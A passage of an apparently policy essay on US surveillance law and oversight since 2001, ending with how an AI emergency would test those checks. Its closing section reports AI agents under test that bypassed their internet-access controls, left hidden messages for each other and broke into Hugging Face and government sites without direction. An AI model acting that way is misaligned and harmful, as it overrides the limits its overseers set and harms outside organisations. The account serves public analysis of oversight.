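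The officials who resisted took a professional risk, but their achievement was fairly narrow. Warrantless interception of content continued for almost three more years. Comey even let his department keep cooperating while the White House was overruling it, because Goldsmith advised that the President's view of the law bound the whole executive branch. The public did not learn of the confrontation until much later.

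### Moving the programme under FISA

The government gradually persuaded the FISA Court to approve all three kinds of collection.

| What the NSA collected | First court approval | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata in bulk | July 2004 | The NSA ended the programme in 2011 |
| Telephone metadata in bulk | May 2006 | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| Content of international communications | January 2007 | Congress passed new laws in 2007 and 2008 |

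To collect internet metadata, the government used the part of FISA that covers devices recording the source and destination of communications. That part allows collection that is relevant to a terrorism investigation. Judge Kollar-Kotelly accepted that all the metadata could be relevant, because analysts needed to search it to find terrorists they did not yet know about. Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless* called her "indulgent" for letting the NSA stretch such a low standard to cover bulk collection. She imposed conditions, but the NSA broke them. Judge John Bates later wrote that the agency had exceeded its authority continuously for years, but he let the programme resume on a larger scale.

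The New York Times revealed the interception of content in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush confirmed that part of the programme the next day but said nothing about the metadata. According to the leaked NSA draft, one telephone company then became worried about handing over call records voluntarily and wanted a court order. The government got one in May 2006 under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI demand business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation.

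The FISA Court's orders required telephone companies to give the NSA records of most Americans' calls, including local ones, every day. The court renewed the orders about every 90 days. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why the collection was legal until August 2013, seven years after the first order.

The court's rules let analysts search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met this standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the system of privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". He temporarily required the NSA to get his approval for individual searches but did not end the programme.

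The content of communications was harder to fit into FISA. In January 2007 one judge let the NSA decide whether there was probable cause to monitor particular foreign numbers and addresses. That spring, Judge Roger Vinson refused to renew the order on those terms because FISA required a judge to make the probable cause decision. He approved a stricter version, and the administration asked Congress to change the law.

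The DOJ Office of the Inspector General accepted that bringing Stellar Wind under FISA was complicated and depended on new legal theories that some judges might reject. It still thought the government should have begun the transition earlier, as the programme turned from a temporary response to the attacks into a permanent surveillance tool.

### The laws of 2007 and 2008

Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007. The Act removed surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad from FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, even if the NSA tapped a cable inside the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could authorise this collection for up to a year, and the FISA Court reviewed only the procedures for deciding who was abroad. The Act expired after six months and a short extension.

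The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced the Protect America Act with Section 702, which gave the court a larger role. The act also added some protections that had not existed before 2001. For example, the government now generally needed a court order to target an American abroad, where the Attorney General's approval had previously been enough. Congress also ordered the inspectors general to investigate Stellar Wind, which led to the report on the hospital visit.

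The most contentious part of the 2008 Act protected companies that had helped with the surveillance. Customers had filed about 40 lawsuits, including one against AT&T that relied on a former technician's account of a secret room in its San Francisco building. The Act required judges to dismiss such a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request stating that the President had authorised the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not decide whether the surveillance had been legal.

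The Act did not require the approval to have come from the Attorney General. This mattered because a Senate committee found that one of the letters to companies had cited the President's counsel instead. That letter covered less than sixty days, which is consistent with its being for the renewal that Comey had refused to certify.

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a national disaster and could not defend themselves without revealing secrets. They also feared that companies would refuse to help in the next crisis. Opponents replied that Congress had made companies liable in 1978 so that they would refuse illegal requests. Qwest, a Denver telephone company, reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court order, so refusal was at least possible. Immunity was a reasonable response to the companies' difficult position, but it also removed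 the best chance of getting a court to rule on Stellar Wind. A federal appeals court upheld the immunity law in 2011.

### Why the other lawsuits failed

To sue in federal court, people must have standing, meaning that the conduct they challenge has injured them or is about to. This is hard to show when surveillance is secret. In August 2006 Judge Anna Diggs Taylor in Detroit ruled that the interception of content was unconstitutional. The following year an appeals court threw out her ruling by two votes to one, because the journalists, academics and lawyers who had sued could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications.

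They could not get the proof from the government either, because the state secrets privilege allows it to withhold evidence if disclosure would harm national security. Sometimes a judge must dismiss the whole case because neither side can argue it fairly without that evidence.

The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, came closest to overcoming both obstacles. In 2004 the government accidentally gave its lawyers a classified document that they said showed surveillance of their calls. An appeals court ruled that the document was a state secret and that the lawyers could not describe it from memory. A trial judge later decided from public evidence alone that the surveillance had violated FISA, and he awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each. The appeals court reversed his decision in 2012 because FISA's damages provision did not let people sue the federal government itself.

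The Supreme Court made such cases harder still in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 on the day Congress created it, saying they had to take expensive precautions to protect conversations with people abroad. The Court held, five to four, that their fears were too speculative. It noted that criminal defendants could challenge the surveillance, since the government had to notify them if it used the evidence. But prosecutors did not start telling defendants when evidence came from Section 702 until later that year.

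In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that FISA had not displaced the state secrets privilege. A lawsuit that AT&T customers filed in 2008 over the NSA's access to the company's network also ended in 2022, without a final ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

### The leak of 2013

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. The government soon confirmed the programme, and thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to investigate it.

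The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) drew on secret court opinions, classified briefings and a demonstration at the NSA. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The law allowed the FBI to obtain records relevant to an investigation, but telephone companies were sending almost everyone's records to the NSA, with no link to any particular investigation at the time. The majority also thought the programme raised concerns under the First and Fourth Amendments and had "shown only limited value", as Just Security reported.

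The government had argued that Congress approved the programme by renewing Section 215 after some members had received secret briefings. PCLOB rejected this argument. According to Techdirt (2014), the board thought it would undermine people's ability to know what the law is and hold their representatives responsible for it. That seems right, because members of Congress who do not know how an agency has interpreted a law cannot approve the interpretation by voting to renew the law.

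President Obama could have stopped asking the FISA Court for new orders, but he wanted Congress to create a replacement first. A year later, PCLOB still described its main recommendation as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015).

The leaked Verizon order also gave the American Civil Liberties Union standing to sue, because the ACLU was a Verizon customer and could now prove that the NSA was collecting its records. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously that the programme was illegal. The judges said that if every American's call records were relevant to terrorism investigations, the word "relevant" would hardly limit anything. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional or order it to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what to do.

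Section 215 lapsed on 1 June, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The Act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and several other laws. Agencies had to use a specific term, such as a name or telephone number, to limit what they requested. The telephone companies kept the records, and with a court order the NSA could get the records of a suspect's contacts and of those contacts' own contacts. The Act also set up a panel of outside lawyers to advise the FISA Court and required the government to declassify the court's significant opinions where practicable.

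Under the replacement system, the NSA still obtained more than 500 million call records in 2017 from orders aimed at 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted all the records it had collected since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system early in 2019, after the system had cost about $100 million and given the FBI new information only twice.

### What happened to the Patriot Act powers

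Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. Because it acted so quickly, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2004 it added the "lone wolf" clause to FISA with the same expiry date.

| Power | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen powers, including the computer trespasser exception | Two short extensions | Congress made them permanent in March 2006 |
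| Section 215 business records orders | Nine | Congress narrowed them in 2015, and they expired in March 2020 |
| "Roving" wiretaps that follow a target between companies | Nine | Expired in March 2020 |
| Surveillance of a "lone wolf" terrorist | Nine | Expired in March 2020 |

Renewals lasted from a few weeks to about four and a half years. In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of another renewal, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House never held a final vote. The expired powers can still be used for investigations that began, or offences that occurred, before they expired.

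Because of the lapse, FISA business records orders for new investigations have returned to their narrower pre-2001 form. They cover common carriers, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental companies, and the FBI needs specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent. The FBI probably could not use one to get records from the hosting company in Virginia.

### Did the surveillance stop attacks?

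The evidence that Stellar Wind was useful is weak. The NSA sent the FBI a large number of leads, most of them American telephone numbers. The FBI twice studied the results of leads from the metadata, counting a lead as significant if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. In the first study 1.2% of leads were significant, and in the second none were. Senior FBI officials told Congress that the programme was valuable, based partly on the first study.

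The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also looked at five cases that officials often cited as successes. In some of them, Stellar Wind had led the FBI to take useful steps, but in others the connection was hard to see. The office concluded that the programme "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The programme also led FBI agents to assess many people who turned out to have no connection to terrorism, and the bureau kept their names, home addresses and details of their jobs, travel and families.

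Mueller said he would not dismiss a programme because few of its leads worked out. Hayden suggested it had helped by showing that the country had fewer terrorists than officials had feared. Both points are reasonable, since one lead could matter enormously and a negative result can be useful. But it is hard to imagine what evidence would have shown that the programme was not worth keeping.

The later telephone records programme did no better. PCLOB found no case in which it had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack, according to Common Dreams (2014). The board found only one case in seven years in which the programme had arguably identified an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin. He was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. In 2020 an appeals court found that officials had exaggerated the programme's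 importance even in his case. The court ruled that collecting his records had been illegal but upheld his conviction.

The two dissenting members of PCLOB, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test. They thought the records might help agents rule out a domestic connection after an attack abroad, or be essential in some future case.

The evidence for surveillance of particular foreigners under Section 702 is better. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who was living in Colorado, wrote to ask about making explosives. The FBI identified him and stopped his plan to bomb the New York subway. In a separate 2014 report, PCLOB found about 30 cases, most of them abroad, in which Section 702 had revealed terrorists or plots previously unknown to the government. The government therefore got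 more from following known suspects than from collecting everyone's records to find unknown ones.

### Do emergency powers only ever grow?

According to the ratchet theory, governments gain powers in an emergency and do not fully give them up afterwards, so they enter each crisis with more powers than they had before the last one. This could happen after 2001 because agencies had built systems and hired people to use the new powers, and because politicians feared that voters would blame them for the next attack if they had voted to end a programme. In March 2004, according to Gonzales's notes, Andrew Card told congressional leaders that it would be "hard to explain" if an attack occurred that the programme could have stopped.

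The change of president in 2009 did not reverse much either. The journalist Charlie Savage, in *On the 25th Anniversary of 9/11*, refers to the surveillance state that Obama "inherited and kept". An essay published by Temple University blames the design of constitutions, which generally cover how emergencies begin in much more detail than how they must end.

The best-known critics of the ratchet theory are two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argue against the view that courts should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in a crisis as in normal times. They doubt that the theory's supporters have identified a mechanism that would make powers grow but not shrink. Later governments can repeal a law as well as extend it, and people who get used to new restrictions could also get used to new freedoms. A power that does survive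 may have done so because it was useful. Posner and Vermeule also suggest that a ratchet could work in the other direction, with each crisis leaving behind stronger rights.

In a later article, Vermeule (2008) accepted that presidents usually gain authority in emergencies and asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. This framing is fair because a government facing a new threat may well need new powers.

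The history since 2001 supports both sides:

| What happened | Which side it supports |
|---|---|
| Warrantless collection of content led to Section 702 | The ratchet theory, unless Section 702 survived because it worked |
| Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring Patriot Act powers permanent | The ratchet theory |
| FISA's emergency period grew from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008 | The ratchet theory |
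| Bulk collection of internet and telephone metadata ended | Posner and Vermeule |
| Congress required court orders for targeting Americans abroad | Posner and Vermeule |
| Three powers expired in 2020 | Posner and Vermeule |
| Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 | Unclear, because collection continues and Congress may restore it |

Emergency powers can therefore be rolled back. But ending the bulk collection of telephone records took about fourteen years, and it is hard to argue that the programme lasted that long because it was useful.

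Secrecy is probably the main reason the programme survived, and it weakens Posner and Vermeule's argument. Legislators can correct an excessive power only if they know about it. Congress renewed Section 215 several times while most Americans, and many members of Congress, did not know how the government was using it. The judges and senior officials who did know tightened the rules but kept the programme going. Congress ended the programme within two years of the public finding out.

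Expiry dates also helped to limit surveillance. Opponents of the three powers that lapsed in 2020 did not need enough votes to repeal them, because the powers expired when Congress failed to agree on renewing them. Expiry dates were much less effective when the person who wanted the power also decided whether to renew it. Stellar Wind's authorisation expired every few weeks, but Bush kept renewing it for more than five years.

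## Who checks the agencies, and how quickly

Everyone who reviewed Stellar Wind before each renewal worked for the President. Surveillance programmes now have more overseers, some of whom do not answer to the President. But only judges can order surveillance to stop, and most other overseers would hear about an emergency measure after it had begun. Several overseers are also weaker in late 2026 than they were two years earlier.

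### The FISA Court

The Chief Justice picks the FISA Court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts. A judge normally sees an application before surveillance starts, and can refuse it or demand changes. In an emergency, the Attorney General has to notify a judge at the outset but has up to seven days to submit a full application.

The FISA Court would oversee only part of the response in Virginia. Ordinary federal judges handle criminal warrants and wiretaps. No judge has to approve government purchases of internet records, monitoring done with a victim's consent, or most of what the NSA collects abroad.

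In most cases the judge hears only from the government, so an application with missing facts can easily succeed. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email. Locke Step argues that the case supports judicial approval, because the inspector general had sworn statements to check, whereas a query leaves only a log entry. That is a fair point, but the errors were discovered only because the investigation was so politically controversial, and few FISA targets get that much attention afterwards.

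Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outside advisers, mostly lawyers with security clearances. A judge is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended this requirement to every annual review of Section 702, except where an appointment would cause undue delay. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the advisers had real influence. In 2025 the advisers warned that screening foreign travellers against data on drug trafficking would expose more information about Americans, and the government limited what the NSA could share.

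Whether an AI agent can be a FISA "person" is a new question, so a judge would probably want an adviser. But the adviser might have only a few days to work on it, would not represent the target, and could not appeal.

After approving surveillance, the court relies heavily on the government to report its own mistakes. The court's rules require the government to disclose violations, and lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division write most of the reports about FBI searches. These lawyers cannot log in to the FBI's search systems. They work from records that the FBI sends them each week and ask questions when something looks wrong.

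### The overdue ruling

The court's ruling of 17 March 2026, in which it criticised tools for filtering Americans' messages, is still secret. The law gave the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify it or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. The American Prospect (2026) pointed out that the public knows about the ruling mainly from press reports.

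Pressure from both parties has so far failed to get the surveillance ruling published. The Republican chairman and the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for publication by 15 May. In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, wrote to senators that he expected to meet the September deadline. On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by 6 November, including the names of the officials responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* noted that the ruling was still unpublished on 4 December.

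The New York Times has reported that the Justice Department is appealing, but an appeal would not obviously excuse the delay, because the government could have published a summary instead. Senior officials have asked Congress to restore Section 702 by 9 December, so Congress could vote on renewal before the public can read the court's latest criticisms.

### Congress

The President must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The judiciary committees share responsibility for FISA and receive regular reports on it. Committee members can question officials in secret and demand documents, but they cannot veto an operation. To stop one, Congress would have to pass a law or cut off the money, and the President could veto either.

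The general duty to inform the committees has no fixed deadline. For covert action, such as secretly influencing events abroad, the President can temporarily limit notice to eight congressional leaders. George W. Bush's administration also limited its Stellar Wind briefings to a small group, although domestic surveillance is not covert action in that sense. A president might do the same in an AI emergency, and could reasonably argue that a leak would warn the agent's operator.

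Members of Congress who learn of a problem cannot easily disclose it. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a debate, but their colleagues can discipline them or remove their access to classified information, so they tend to give vague warnings instead. In April, Senator Wyden told colleagues that the FISA Court had found "major compliance problems", but he could say little about them.

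In 2024 Congress gave its leaders, and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees, the right to attend FISA Court hearings or send up to two staff. The Justice Department then wrote rules that bar observers from taking notes, limit whom they can talk to and exclude them from some parts of a hearing. Staff must accept the rules to attend, but members of Congress do not have to. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee complained about the restrictions in November 2025.

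Oversight may soon become tougher. Jim Himes will take over the House Intelligence Committee in January and has promised "aggressive" oversight, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. An emergency in December would reach the committees just before their leadership changed.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate their own departments and agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, and others cover the NSA, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as a group. They can read classified files and interview staff, but can only recommend changes. The Attorney General can block an inquiry by the Justice Department's inspector general that would need sensitive intelligence, but Congress must then receive the reasons.

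Inspectors general usually investigate thoroughly but slowly. Their main report on Stellar Wind appeared almost eight years after the programme began. Complaints from staff can move faster. If an intelligence employee reports a serious abuse, the intelligence agencies' inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. So if an employee who knows about an unlawful emergency programme is willing to report it, Congress could hear about it within about three weeks.

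Inspectors general now have more reason to worry about their jobs. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled in September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those fired, but the office had only an acting head when it finished its review of FBI searches that autumn.

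### Privacy officers

Agencies such as the NSA have their own privacy and civil liberties officers. These officers could be the first overseers to see an emergency plan, because they work in the same building as the people writing it. They can suggest a narrower search or a shorter time limit before anything starts. But they work for the head of the agency, who can ignore their advice or leave them out of the planning, and outsiders may never find out.

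Under a 2022 executive order, the Director of National Intelligence's privacy officer helps assess priorities for intercepting communications and can make binding decisions on complaints from people in approved foreign countries. Americans have no equivalent procedure. The officer's office was still active in early 2026, when PCLOB staff thanked it for helping with their requests for information. By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, laid off nearly all the staff of its civil rights and civil liberties office in March 2025.

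### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can read classified documents and question officials, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. It can advise agencies before they adopt a policy, though its most influential work has come afterwards, in public reports such as its 2014 report on telephone records.

Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, staff can finish some projects that the full board had already approved, which is how they published their report on Section 702 in April 2026. Opening a new investigation of an AI emergency would probably require a vote that the board cannot hold.

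Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported doubts about the board's independence. The staff report does describe the FBI's unrecorded searches and criticise the bureau's outdated computers. But it appeared sixteen days after the FISA Court's secret ruling, and it covers only procedures that the court had approved by 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy nonetheless took it as leaving "little doubt" that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith.

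Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their removal illegal, as Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. On 1 July the federal appeals court in Washington put his ruling on hold. According to Bloomberg Law, the judges said that the President can fire such officials unless a law explicitly restricts that power, and that the board's statute does not.

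The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about Rebecca Slaughter, a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the President could fire her without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent on which Congress had relied when it created many independent agencies. In October the Court declined to hear a fired labour board member's case, which National Law Review read as confirming that the ruling covers that board.

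*Slaughter* makes the privacy board's case harder but does not settle it. The decision probably covers commissions with executive powers such as suing in federal court, issuing binding rules and deciding claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The board does none of these things. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) noted. In December 2025, the appeals court had suggested that bodies with "purely advisory functions" might still be protected, National Law Review reported.

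The fired members therefore have a decent argument that Congress could protect them, but they must also show that it did, which looks harder. At a hearing on 17 November, their lawyer argued that Congress had signalled its intention by moving the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting the statutory clause that said members served at the President's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). This is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but it isn't the explicit restriction that the judges asked for in 2025. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A victory could restore the quorum if both members' terms still allowed them to return.

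Even a full board might have no role in an AI emergency, because its job is to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. It could probably review the response if someone used the agent in Virginia to shut down hospitals and frighten the public, but probably not if a foreign service was stealing designs or a laboratory had lost control of an experiment.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has reviewed Section 702 as a whole, including its use against hackers, because the programme also serves counterterrorism. It could review Section 702 searches during an AI emergency on the same grounds, but it would have much less basis for reviewing an FBI operation under an ordinary criminal warrant. Congress could remove doubt about the board's authority by adding AI emergencies to its remit, though this would achieve little unless the board had enough members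 to vote.

### The evidence that oversight works

The best evidence comes from the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The National Security Division reviewed 9,089 of these searches from the year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024 and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes what went wrong.

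| Violation | Searches |
|---|---|
| No advance approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Too little evidence that the search would find foreign intelligence | 18 |
| Search broader than the one approved | 13 |
| Search about the media without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |

Most of these are not signs of an agency spying on its critics. Nearly half of the missing approvals came in the first two months of the new rule, when staff were still getting used to it. The FISA Court also saw improvement in 2025. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier, and credited oversight with exposing the old problems.

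### The evidence that it doesn't

The 98.6% compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI had labelled as being about Americans. The filter that let analysts pick out one person's messages was available for most of the year in question, but it left no record, so auditors could not review those searches. Nobody knows how often analysts used it on Americans. If they had done so 1,000 times without the required approval, the compliance rate would have been about 89%.

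Some recorded searches also had the wrong label. Government lawyers checked 10,667 searches labeled as being about foreigners and found that 64 (0.6%) were about Americans. FBI staff had run those 64 searches without the extra safeguards.

The administration has presented its figures with fewer caveats. On 25 March 2026, eight days after the secret ruling, it published a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which gave a compliance rate of 98.9% and specified that this was for searches the FBI had identified. FBI Director Kash Patel was less careful when he told Congress that the FBI's searches were over 99% compliant "per the FISA Court itself", quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. IBTimes UK reported that Wired found no mention of the court's criticisms in any of the seven fact sheets issued that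 month.

The inspector general's review had limits too. Investigators interviewed 26 people and read many documents, but they relied on the National Security Division's judgments and did not check individual searches themselves. The review covered only one year, and investigators declined to say that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

They also worried about who would do the checking in future. The FBI's audit office had three employees and three contractors for its national security work, and a hiring freeze had stopped it from filling more than a dozen vacancies. The bureau then moved the office into another division and abolished its top post. The legal duty to review every search for an American expired on 20 April 2026. The FBI had said it would keep working with the Justice Department to review them all, but it could now abandon that commitment without a change in the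 law.

The FBI's Deputy Director must approve searches about politicians and journalists. The inspector general suggested that the bureau record every request, including those refused, but the FBI rejected this, saying it would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. Without records of refusals, it is hard to tell whether the Deputy Director is scrutinising requests. Searches in the wider category that includes religious figures rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the FBI had not formally studied why.

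### How both can be true

Auditors have become good at checking the searches they can see, but they are much worse at finding searches that the computer does not record. An FBI employee could follow every on-screen instruction and still break the rules by using the filter. The compliance rate could therefore improve while searches made with the filter went unchecked.

The filter's history also gives some support to both sides. A government lawyer noticed the problem in August 2024, apparently while watching FBI staff use the system, and the Justice Department promptly told the FISA Court. The FBI switched the filter off about six months later. Oversight worked as intended, but only after the filter had been in use for ten years.

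An AI emergency would make this weakness more serious. Agencies would be rushing to use new tools, perhaps including AI models that searched in ways nobody had thought to record. They might also run more searches than auditors could review. In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran more than 300 times as many searches for Americans as the Justice Department reviewed in the year after the 2024 reforms.

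### Who would know what in Virginia

Suppose officials find specific evidence on the first day that a foreign intelligence service is running the agent. The Attorney General authorises emergency surveillance under FISA, while the FBI also uses its criminal powers. The overseers would probably learn about it in roughly this order:

| When | Who | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| First day | FISA Court judge | That emergency surveillance has started, but perhaps few details |
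| First day | Ordinary federal judge | The sworn facts behind any search warrant |
| First day | Agency privacy officers | The plan, if someone consults them |
| First day | Congressional leaders | The outline, if the White House decides to brief them |
| First week | FISA Court judge | The full application, which the judge can refuse |
| First week | Ordinary federal judge | Applications for any emergency wiretap or metadata recording, within 48 hours |
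| First week | Intelligence committees | The main facts, probably in a secret briefing |
| First week | Congressional defence committees | Any sensitive Cyber Command operation against the operator's server abroad, generally within 48 hours |
| First week or two | FBI and Justice Department auditors | Which Americans the FBI has searched for in Section 702 data, if the system recorded the searches |
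| First month | FISA Court | Violations that government lawyers have found and reported |
| First month | Inspectors general | Complaints from staff, which could reach Congress within three weeks |
| First month | Judiciary committees | Little, unless they ask or the administration briefs them before the next regular report |
| First month | PCLOB | Probably nothing |

A FISA Court judge could stop the emergency surveillance within about a week. That is fairly quick for government, but the FBI could copy an enormous amount of data in that time. Within a month, the public might know that an AI agent had attacked American companies but, unless somebody leaked the details, still know almost nothing about the surveillance.

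This timetable depends on officials using the legal procedures. If the President secretly ordered surveillance outside FISA, the court might not know about it, as happened in the first months of Stellar Wind. The first objection would probably have to come from a government lawyer who knew about the order or a company that refused to carry it out.

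## How an AI crisis would press on the limits

Events in 2026 gave a partial preview of an AI emergency. From July, AI companies admitted that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and in November a run of technical failures looked for a while like a foreign attack. Nobody appears to have publicly asked for new powers to monitor domestic networks in response. But in both cases people had to act before they knew who was responsible, and a worse incident could lead to strong demands for such powers.

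### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a hacking test and were looking for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they bypassed the controls on their internet access, left messages for one another and entered other companies' systems, all without human direction. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

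| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, makes repairs and then restarts the tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
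| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility in public |

OpenAI had warning signs more than seven weeks before the alert that made it stop. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it still did not know which AI model the attacker had used. To Hugging Face, the attack looked much like the Virginia example and could have come from a foreign state or a criminal. The agents actually belonged to an American laboratory that had lost control of an experiment, a case FISA does not cover.

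Much of the public account comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partial check on it. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for a total of six days. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, and Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, objected to reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

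On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that they read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and took public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything at the commission. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education civil rights site using a crude method. It also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

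OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, so the disclosure was less alarming than some of the headlines, but the timing is more worrying. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and expected its review to take months. The public learned only in September that OpenAI's models had also hacked an Australian government health statistics site on 18 June.

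### The November outages

At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance air traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 pm. It was the longest halt to American air travel since 11 September 2001, as Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) noted. Microsoft's email had failed the day before. Over the next four days, problems also hit JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the NSA's classified internal network.

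Officials first feared that another country was attacking the air traffic system. The White House activated its Situation Room, FBI agents went to FAA facilities, and the FBI director, the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call (Ma 2026, *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*). By the next day, officials had concluded it was not an attack. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said they had seen no online chatter about a hack, and that the network recovered once the FAA disconnected the site where the trouble started.

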